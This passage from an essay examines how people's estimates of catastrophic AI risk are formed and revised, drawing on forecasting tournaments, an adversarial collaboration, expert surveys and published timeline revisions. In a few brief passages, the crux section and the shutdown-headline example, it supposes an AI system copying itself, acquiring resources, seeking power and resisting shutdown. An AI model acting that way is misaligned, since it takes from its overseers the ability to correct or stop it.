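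The test is better at catching fickle people than stubborn ones. In simulations, a person who gave each piece of evidence only three-quarters of its proper strength moved about 27% too little, but a single person's history of estimates can't prove this, because rational estimates can also barely move for years if each quiet month is slightly reassuring. More seriously, someone who ignores evidence passes, because her estimates look just like those of a person who never received it. The test also doesn't reliably detect a bad starting estimate. A sceptic who avoids the subject and a campaigner who got 60% from her friends and never reconsidered it would both pass.

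Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same arithmetic to work out how much a thoughtful estimate should move. An estimate that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time will take 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, or four to five a week for ten years. Starting from 5%, the average is 475 steps. By this standard, somebody who follows AI closely and has said 5% for years looks suspiciously steady. But the result assumes that evidence arrives in small pieces. One reply to the post imagined a catastrophe that is equally likely to strike at any time in the next ten years and gives no warning. The estimate would then fall by a fraction of a point each week and never jump unless the catastrophe happened. The two sides agreed that nobody should try to make more one-point revisions. They also noted that people leave emotional ups and downs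 out of the numbers they report, so a forecaster whose published figure is steady may still waver in private.

### Regressions on past revisions

Economists have mostly worried about forecasters who move too slowly. Suppose news justifies raising a forecast from 40 to 60, but the forecaster goes to 50, then 55, then 57.5. Anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the second. A rational forecaster would go straight to 60, and her next revision would be zero on average.

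Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test by checking whether forecasters' revisions correlate with their earlier ones. In forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, he found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests. The motive may be a dislike of large, rapid changes because such changes look inconsistent. This would fit the pattern that Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found in about 1,200 forecast adjustments in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*. A public figure with a well-known p(doom) might dislike large, rapid changes for the same reason.

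Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare revisions with what eventually happened. They take the average forecast of a group and regress its error on its latest revision. In one of their models, a share λ of forecasters misses the news each quarter, and the others learn everything. This gives:

average error = λ/(1 − λ) × average revision + unpredictable surprise

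If half the group misses the news, λ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1. When the average forecast rises by one point, the outcome will typically be one point above the new forecast. In American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the multiplier implied that forecasters looked at the news every six to seven months. Under a second model, in which everyone follows the news but sees it imperfectly, forecasters gave new information less than half of its full weight. Results were similar for academics, banks and other businesses, so professional incentives probably weren't the main cause.

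A group can be slow to revise its forecasts even if every member is rational. In the first model, people who read the news revise fully, and the group lags because others haven't read it yet and so have no reason to revise. To find out whether individuals cling to their old forecasts, we have to track each person's forecasts over time. Fuhrer (2019) did this in *Intrinsic expectations persistence* and found that forecasters anchor to their own past forecasts, which he thinks rules out both of the explanations that treat them as rational.

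For AI risk, the choice between these regressions depends on which questions will resolve. Nobody can calculate the error of a forecast about 2100 until the outcome is known. To use errors now, researchers would have to ask questions that resolve within a year or two, such as benchmark scores, company revenues or the cost of AI accidents, and assume that people who update slowly on those also update slowly on catastrophe. Nordhaus's test needs no outcome, so they could apply it to p(doom) directly. However, it requires at least three estimates from each person, and the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of people who answered twice gives only one revision per person. With just a few rounds, two rises in a row may reflect two real surprises. Asking about many unrelated subjects would help, because repeated surprises in the same direction are unlikely on all of them.

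Even a clear correlation between successive revisions needs interpreting. *Analyzing fixed-event forecast revisions* (2013) explains that economists usually read a positive correlation as smoothing and a negative one as over-reaction. But a negative correlation can also come from noise, since a careless answer that is too high tends to be followed by a lower one. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professional forecasters revise inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts. They explain this partly by the cost of revising, so a person's stated forecast may be out of date even when their credence is not. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found over-reaction to weak evidence and under-reaction to strong evidence in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If a researcher makes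 both mistakes, over-reacting to every worrying anecdote and under-reacting to major results, a regression could show nothing unusual.

Results from one period also may not apply to the next. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, report that the multipliers were unstable when they ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression on individual inflation forecasters. If multipliers are unstable even for inflation, which has decades of data, we shouldn't put much trust in one estimated from a few years of AI forecasts.

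### Changing one influence at random

All of these tests look for irregularities in the numbers. They can show that something other than evidence may be affecting the estimates, but they are poor at identifying it. An experiment that changes one influence and keeps the evidence the same is far more informative, and the AI Impacts surveys already do this for question wording.

A pollster could just as easily assign anonymity at random, telling half of a company's researchers that their estimates will appear under their names and promising the other half that nobody could trace their answers. The difference between the two groups' estimates would measure strategic reporting.

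The experiment needs more people than some groups of interest contain. AI researchers' estimates vary so widely that the pollster would need about 175 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With 20 executives in each half, the pollster could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 5% versus 29%.

Respondents must also believe the promise. One solution is a version of randomised response, a method that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. The pollster asks whether a person's estimate is above 10%, and each respondent secretly rolls a die. On a 1 or 2 he says yes whatever he thinks, and otherwise he tells the truth. A yes therefore doesn't prove that his estimate is above 10%, but the pollster can still work out roughly how many estimates are. If 60% of the group say yes, about a third of the group did so because of the die, and about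 40% of the remaining two-thirds have estimates above 10%. The die adds noise, so the pollster needs an even larger group.

Changing the order of survey questions can reveal imitation. Half the respondents would give their own estimate and then guess their colleagues' average, while the other half would guess first. If those who guess first give personal estimates closer to their guesses, thinking about the group is moving their estimates towards what they believe the average to be. A similar experiment could ask about feelings before or after the estimate.

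If randomly assigned groups give different estimates, the influence had an effect, but the difference doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. People asked to think about their colleagues before answering may remember good reasons to defer to them. A survey that takes a few minutes also can't reproduce ten years in the same office, so a small effect in the survey doesn't rule out a large one over a career.

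### Natural experiments

Nobody can assign researchers to employers at random, but outside events sometimes create something close to a random experiment. Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the attacks of 11 September 2001 this way, because their timing was unrelated to how economists make forecasts. Professional forecasters are usually slow to revise, but soon after the attacks this slowness largely disappeared. Forecasters can evidently revise quickly when the news is impossible to miss.

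A change of employer is an imperfect test of professional incentives, because a change in belief can prompt the move. Suppose a hundred academics join AI companies and their average risk estimate falls from 10% to 5%. Salaries and shares could have changed their minds, but academics who become less worried are also more willing to take such jobs. The same problem affects nearly every comparison of this kind, since people choose their jobs, friends and reading partly because of what they already believe.

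Asking the academics for their estimates several times helps. If the estimates fell in the year before they received an offer, the new job didn't cause the fall. A better approach is to find people whose beliefs didn't affect whether they changed jobs. For example, governments award some work visas by lottery. Among researchers who had all accepted company jobs abroad, the winners and losers should have had similar estimates before the lottery, so a later difference would come from the job. That difference might still reflect evidence, since the winners would see unreleased models. Asking both groups again once the models were public would help separate the effect of that evidence from the job's other influences.

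Researchers could also use the dates when employees' shares vest. An employee who joined in March might receive her first shares the following March, and one who joined in September would receive hers the following September. These dates depend on when employees were hired and have nothing to do with news about AI. If employees' public risk estimates rose in the weeks after their own vesting dates, whatever the month, they had been holding back until they received their shares. The researchers would have to keep following employees who leave, because otherwise the departure of worried employees would lower the average estimate.

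Vesting would be a weak test of whether money affects what people sincerely believe, because an employee still owns her shares after they vest and has as much reason as before to hope that the company does well. A better test would use occasions when a company lets only some employees sell, perhaps those with at least two years' service. It should compare people just above and just below the cutoff, whether or not they sold, because the most worried employees are likely to sell first.

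The table gives the most promising test for each influence and the explanation that would be hardest to rule out.

| Influence | Trace it should leave | Best test | Chief confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Estimates jump at events the person had predicted, then sink as she calms down | Treat anxiety in a random half of a worried group | Calmer people may read less about AI |
| Hope and avoidance | Estimates stay low after bad news | Pay a random half to read the results they had skipped | The skipped results may be unrepresentative |
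| Anchoring | Estimates lie close to a number heard beforehand | Show people random numbers first | Some people had no estimate of their own |
| Habit | Revisions follow one another in the same direction | Regress later revisions on earlier ones across many questions | Repeated real surprises |
| Imitation | Estimates drift towards the group's figure | Ask about colleagues' estimates first or last, at random | Colleagues' opinions are partly evidence |
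| Incentive affecting belief | Anonymous estimates change after a change of job or wealth | Compare winners and losers of a visa lottery | Inside information at the new job |
| Incentive affecting statements | Named estimates differ from anonymous ones | Assign anonymity at random | Respondents may not trust the promise |
| Question wording | Similar groups give different answers | Assign wordings at random | The wordings may describe different events |
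| Choice of respondents | The group's figure changes while its members' estimates do not | Follow the same people over time | Some people drop out because of their views |

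## Experiments in which people argued about the risk and revised

In four studies, researchers collected people's judgements of AI risk, exposed them to arguments, and let them revise. Skilled forecasters argued for months and barely changed their estimates. At a public lecture, a third of the people who answered both before and after raised their estimates within about an hour.

### The 2022 tournament

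The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants, whom *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians for harm from AI by 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity:

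| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The Institute couldn't pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, so it offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Participants could predict these forecasts without agreeing with them, since someone who put the risk of extinction at 40% could still correctly predict a median of 3%.

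The Institute hopes that skill at predicting other people's forecasts will help identify reliable long-range forecasters. According to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right. People often guess what others think by starting from their own opinion, so anyone with an unusual estimate will tend to predict others badly, even if the estimate is correct.

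Few participants changed their minds, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion left neither side materially closer to the other's view. In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One doubted that written comment threads were adequate for such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another often waited more than a week for feedback and by then no longer remembered the details well. If many participants had this experience, the tournament tested the effect of hasty written exchanges between busy people.

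One commenter also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk, and about 42% of the expert sample had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts generally believed. Dropouts can also change a group's median even if nobody has been persuaded.

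The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk, so neither group can cite its record as a reason to trust its estimates of extinction risk.

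The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so most participants would have done better on these questions by moving towards the group. The same may not be true of extinction. A median helps when people's errors cancel out, and they may not cancel when most of a group shares the same assumption about how AI will develop.

The questions that settle in 2030 may provide a little more evidence about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. His affirming it would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of 9, but his not doing so would favour the superforecasters' by a factor of only about 1.09.

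### Two months of argument

Some readers thought the superforecasters would have worried more if they had properly understood the case for AI risk. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state one another's views fairly and work out what evidence would change their minds.

The project recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven worried participants, who were expected to put it above 10%. The worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. The two groups argued on an online forum, and each participant had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The sceptics also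 read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

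| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five of the sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them (another corrected a typing error), and the group's median rose while its mean fell. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

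Measured in odds, the sceptics' median moved nearly two-thirds as far as the worried group's. The worried median moved as it would for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and the sceptical median as it would for a ratio of 1.2. Both moves were small. In percentage points, the worried median moved 250 times as far, but that measure makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were, because someone at 0.1% has little room to move in points. If the groups had treated each other as equally reliable, they would have met at about 12.5% by averaging their probabilities, or at about 1.8% by averaging their log odds.

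Even the small movement may have had little to do with the debate. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react to it. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because people were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of these three dropped from 60% to 30%. Another of the six cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose, which sounds more like something learned from an argument. To measure the debate's effect, the Institute would have needed a similar group that followed the same news without debating.

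### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of catastrophe as much as possible. They and the Institute's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on 33 of them.

A good crux is hard to find, partly because of the martingale property, which requires each side's average future estimate to equal its present one. If both sides agree on how likely each answer to a question is, learning the answer will not change the average gap between their estimates, unless some answer would make the lower estimate the higher one. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely each answer is.

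Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 60% chance that some dangerous ability will appear by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 35% if it did and lower it to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% gives the ability a 20% chance of appearing, and would move to 3% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. The gap between their estimates is 24 points now, and would be 32 points if the ability appeared and 9.5 if it didn't. She expects an average gap of 23 points, and he expects 14. Both expect the gap to shrink because each thinks the other has misjudged the chance that the ability will appear.

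One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 points on average, about 5%. Much-discussed topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy made poor cruxes.

The two groups also differed in what evidence would change their estimates. The worried participants' best cruxes mostly concerned progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help develop lethal technologies or try to gain power in harmful ways. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but said they would revise their estimates if one were confirmed in a real system. Research that answers one group's questions might therefore not change the other group's estimates.

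Longer-term forecasts explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

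The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The worried participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. This question covered milder harms as well as a longer period, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the agreement. Milder harm alone was not enough to produce agreement. The worried group's median was still 32%, and the sceptics' 1%, for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

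### Anonymous experts

In the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, participants knew which side they were on, which may have made them reluctant to concede. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people read one another's reasons and revise their answers anonymously, and which is meant to reduce that reluctance. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

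Anonymity prevents experts from copying a colleague just because he is famous, but they can still see what most people answered and move towards the majority. The paper's results compare risks, sectors and scenarios but not the three rounds, so they don't show how much reading other people's reasons changed anyone's rating.

The results from Saeri and colleagues also don't show that the experts came to agree. The study counted a consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale, but experts might meet that standard because they had agreed from the start. They remained divided on some matters. When each expert chose the three risks that most concerned them, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

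The written reasons showed that some disagreements were misunderstandings. When experts rated responsibility for risks to the welfare of AI systems, for example, some were thinking of harm to the systems and others of harm to people. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts. If they had collected only numbers, the confusion would have looked like a difference of opinion, and discussing definitions could have brought the ratings together without anyone learning anything about the risk.

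The estimates also depended on what experts assumed. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophic harm within five years fell from 21.5% to about 12% when experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions. Saeri and colleagues described these precautions only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Two experts could therefore read the same arguments, agree about the technology and still give different estimates.

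### An evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience had much less time. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

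Participants chose from seven ranges of probability. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares summarise as a rise from 50% to 70%. The wide ranges exaggerate the change, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed where they were.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
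|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject.)

We would expect this pattern if people respond to arguments they haven't heard before. Newcomers heard several, while people who knew the subject had already taken most of them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments, such as the idea that training on human writing helps language models understand human values. But only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which would not be surprising if experts were equally likely to raise or lower them.

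Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates no higher, on the whole, than those who had heard little. This is hard to square with the idea that newcomers were catching up, because if the arguments permanently add 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, the people who already knew them should have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, people later hear good replies, or the newcomers who chose to attend a talk with this title were already unusually worried. A follow-up survey a few months later would show whether the newcomers' estimates had dropped back.

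Newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the whole audience, people who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had really changed their beliefs. That may be right, but a persuasive speaker can raise both estimates and confidence without giving good evidence. The survey was anonymous, which Kestin and Soares say reduces but can't eliminate the pressure to give the speaker's answer.

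The two people who ran the survey also ran the event, and Soares had a book to defend. The organisers disclose their roles and note that they studied one event with one speaker presenting one perspective. A useful comparison would give a sceptical speaker the same hour and a similar audience. If newcomers lowered their estimates by 12 points after hearing the sceptic, their answers would depend heavily on whom they heard first.

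### Why the forecasters did not converge

Karger and colleagues think the tournament's participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

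But we would also expect extreme long-range forecasts from someone who sincerely thinks that dangerous AI is a few decades away, and she would have had no reason to predict anything unusual by 2024. The explanation also applies to sceptics, because a sceptic with a 2100 forecast is just as safe from embarrassment. The worried participants who changed their estimates in response to the reaction to GPT-4 weren't stubborn in general, even though two months of argument with sceptics may have moved them very little.

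Lack of understanding is a less likely explanation. After the adversarial collaboration, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as that group did. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and repeating an argument is easier than judging its strength. But after 80 hours, participants had probably grasped the main points. If they had known the arguments before they started, they may have had nothing left to learn from them, and then it was reasonable not to change their estimates.

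The forecasters could still have learned something from the fact that the other side was unconvinced. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing if they held identical beliefs before seeing any evidence. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that they must also have common knowledge of one another's present probabilities and rationality. The forecasters probably didn't start with identical beliefs. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continent.

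These starting points would explain why the same facts left the groups so far apart, but they don't show whether either group is justified in starting where it does. A person may have formed her starting point by studying history carefully or picked it up from friends. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile civilisation is, or perhaps about temperament, and that arguments about AI would not resolve that part.

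Participants also had less reason to defer to each other because of how the Institute chose them. It had recruited the two groups because they disagreed, so a sceptic learned almost nothing about AI from the existence of eleven people more worried than he was. The other group's failure to change its mind over two months was new information, but both groups had that information about each other.

Scientists who argue about experiments often fail to converge too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had tested their rival theories together. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those researchers had new data, whereas the AI forecasters had to work with arguments and guesses about the future.

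### Why agreement would not have proved much

If the two groups had agreed on 5%, that could easily have looked like progress even if they had no new evidence about AI. People can compromise because they are tired, or concede more than they believe out of politeness. They may also conform to the most confident person in the discussion, or copy one another until nobody's estimate reflects their own knowledge.

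The adversarial collaboration suggests how this could happen on a larger scale. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its peers would change their estimates of AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly saw such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That would be sensible if peers revised independently, but if they are all watching one another, one mistaken revision could set off many more.

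Rational people can also disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a headline reports that an AI system resisted being shut down. A worried reader pictures a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless glitch that fits the wording. If her risk estimate rises from 25% to 35% and his stays at 0.1%, the gap grows, though each has responded reasonably to what they think probably happened. More detail about the incident should bring them closer.

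An experimenter could find out why people revise their estimates by randomly assigning them to see either the other side's reasons or its estimates, but not both. If only those who saw the estimates revised their own, they were deferring or conforming. If those who read the reasons revised theirs, the experimenter could give another group deliberately poor arguments for the same conclusion, written in the same confident style. People who were weighing the evidence should revise their estimates less in response to the poor arguments than to the good ones.

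## How published estimates have been revised since 2016

Outside experiments, people revise their risk estimates over years, and nobody yet knows whose estimates are right. Physicists have measured some quantities for well over a century, and later measurements have shown how wrong the earlier ones were. This record gives some idea of how experts revise a published number when the true value eventually becomes known.

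### Physical constants

*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) looked at historical values of the fundamental constants and found that physicists' published margins of error were consistently too small. People in psychological experiments are overconfident in much the same way. A margin has to allow for undiscovered faults in the apparatus, and physicists can only guess how large those are.

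Measurements can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Between 1928 and 1941, three teams published speeds of light of 299,778, 299,774 and 299,776 kilometres per second. They differed by at most 4, but the true speed is about 299,792, so each was at least 14 too low. Albert Michelson had come closer in 1926, with 299,796, so published values became less accurate before they improved.

In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman suggested how this can happen. Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly too low. According to Feynman, physicists who later got a much higher value assumed they had made a mistake and looked for it, while those who got a value near Millikan's didn't look so hard. This is only an anecdote, and the habit he described is partly reasonable. Millikan was a careful experimenter, so a result far from his was some evidence of a fault in the new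 apparatus, but results close to his needed checking too.

A researcher who estimates a 40% risk in a field where surveys report 5% may recheck her argument until she finds a flaw. If she had arrived at 5%, she might have accepted it without further checking. In a worried organisation, she would probably scrutinise the 5% instead. Physicists corrected their error in the speed of light when Louis Essen measured it with microwaves, a method with different faults from the old ones, but nobody has a second method for measuring the probability of extinction.

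### Four surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys provide the longest series of AI risk estimates. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, and the first risk estimate comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines that can do every task | Median risk estimate |
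|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The 5% figures are for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The 10% figure is for future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer to that question was also 5% in 2023.

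Between 2016 and 2023, surveyed researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 14 years earlier but did not change their estimate of the risk. Nearly all of the change in dates came between the second and third surveys, which AI Impacts ran fourteen months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that time. Grace and colleagues report that the forecast date for automating every occupation moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. In the 2024 survey, it was 2098.

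Habit would explain this contrast if researchers noticed the progress but never reconsidered the danger. The contrast could also be reasonable, because respondents answer the question about an extremely bad outcome on the assumption that the machines will exist. Someone who now expects them in 2047 rather than 2061 has no reason to change her answer unless she thinks their arriving fourteen years earlier affects the risk, for example because people will have less time to prepare.

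The question about future AI advances doesn't make this assumption, but its general version has no deadline either. If a researcher thought such machines were 90% likely to arrive eventually, and 5.6% likely to cause a catastrophe if they did, her risk estimate would be about 5%. If GPT-4 then made her certain they would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 5.6%, and she would probably still write 5%.

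In 2023, Sam Altman and other company leaders signed a statement that called for reducing the "risk of extinction from AI", according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* When AI Impacts surveyed researchers a few months later, in October, the median estimate had not changed. If fear or imitation had a strong effect on researchers, we would expect it to appear that year.

Individuals may have changed their estimates even though the median held steady, because each survey reached different people. In 2023 AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. If authors from the new venues were less worried, including them could have hidden a rise in the others' estimates. AI Impacts says the wider group gave similar answers on existential risk, but comparing only the authors from the original two venues would be a better check.

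Then the median doubled in a little over a year, though opinions changed much less. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the mean rose from 16.6% to 18.2%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, compared with between 43% and 48% in 2023, so a shift of three to eight percentage points was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Researchers still disagreed widely, with quartiles of 1% and 25% according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

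The two surveys may also have attracted different kinds of respondents. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% in a year. Even if opinion in the field had not changed, the whole rise could have occurred because researchers with estimates of 10% or more became 1.1 to 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else. Staff from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, were underrepresented. That probably made the rise smaller, since the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more worried than academics.

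Evidence could also explain the rise. AI systems had improved for another fourteen months, and respondents had brought their date for human-level machines forward by five more years. The share who would be most optimistic if AI development went much slower rose from 5% to 9%, according to Portfolio. General alarm about AI explains the rise less well, because it should have increased other worries too. The share with substantial or extreme concern about false information fell from 86% to 83%, and about the manipulation of public opinion from 79% to 77%.

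AI Impacts published the 2024 survey results in September 2026, 21 months after the respondents answered. Company staff were issuing their own warnings at the time of publication, so a reader could easily mistake the 10% for a response to those warnings. To find out why the figure rose, AI Impacts would need to ask the same people repeatedly and record their reasons each time.

### The AI Futures Project

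The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the reasons for its revisions. It forecasts timelines rather than the probability of catastrophe, and it has revised them often, sometimes to earlier dates and sometimes to later ones.

| Revision | Direction | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2025 | Later | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 |
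| December 2025 | Later | A new model put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old model had |
| April 2026 | Earlier | Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Much the same forecasts, with two new methods |
| November 2026 | Earlier | All the authors expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 |

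Kokotajlo had already moved his median when the AI 2027 scenario came out in April 2025, but the story kept its old dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still his most likely year, and that the dates "would be annoying to change". Forecasters rarely admit to inertia, though here it affected a story and not their credences.

Journalists later confused the most likely year with the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 55% over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is after 2029. After the December 2025 revision, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian story, said the end of the world would come later, and contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the group objected that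 major newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. Kokotajlo said his timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still.

The December revision came largely from a change in reasoning. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of it to lower expectations of how far AI would speed up AI research before it could automate coding completely. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also found that progress was slower than in their scenario. Attachment to the scenario can't explain the change, since the revision moved their estimates further from 2027. Imitation might, because many other people also lengthened their timelines that year. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that these people were realising how uneven AI's performance was. If they had all noticed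 the same weaknesses, they would have lengthened their timelines together without copying anybody. To tell whether they imitated each other, we would need to know what each of them thought before hearing from the others.

### The April 2026 revision

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for predicting that coding will be automated sooner than previously forecast. It defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and companies had released new models. The forecasters now thought that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the task length AI must handle to reach the milestone, from three years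 of human work to one.

The shorter doubling time depends partly on data, which are METR's measurements and the new models, and partly on which period a forecaster chooses to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo's one-year threshold is a judgement that no one can check against current measurements.

To see roughly how much the threshold mattered, take a system that can do ten-hour tasks, and count a working year as 2,000 hours. It must double its task length 9.2 times to reach three years and 7.6 times to reach one. At a steady pace, it would take this long:

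| Doubling time | Three-year threshold | One-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 51 months | 42 months |
| 4.25 months | 39 months | 32 months |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about a year and a half, close to the actual revision. The lower threshold accounts for 7 to 9 months of this, depending on which change we make first. The group's model is more complicated and lets the doublings speed up, so the real split may be different. Still, perhaps two-fifths of the revision came from a new opinion about how to read METR's data, although the revision looked like a response to the data themselves.

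Kokotajlo may have had a good reason for that opinion, since somebody who watches AI agents at work could learn that a system able to do a year-long project can do a three-year one by dividing it up. But the new threshold also moved his forecast back towards the scenario that had made him well known. It would help to know when he changed the threshold and whether he had already worked out the resulting date.

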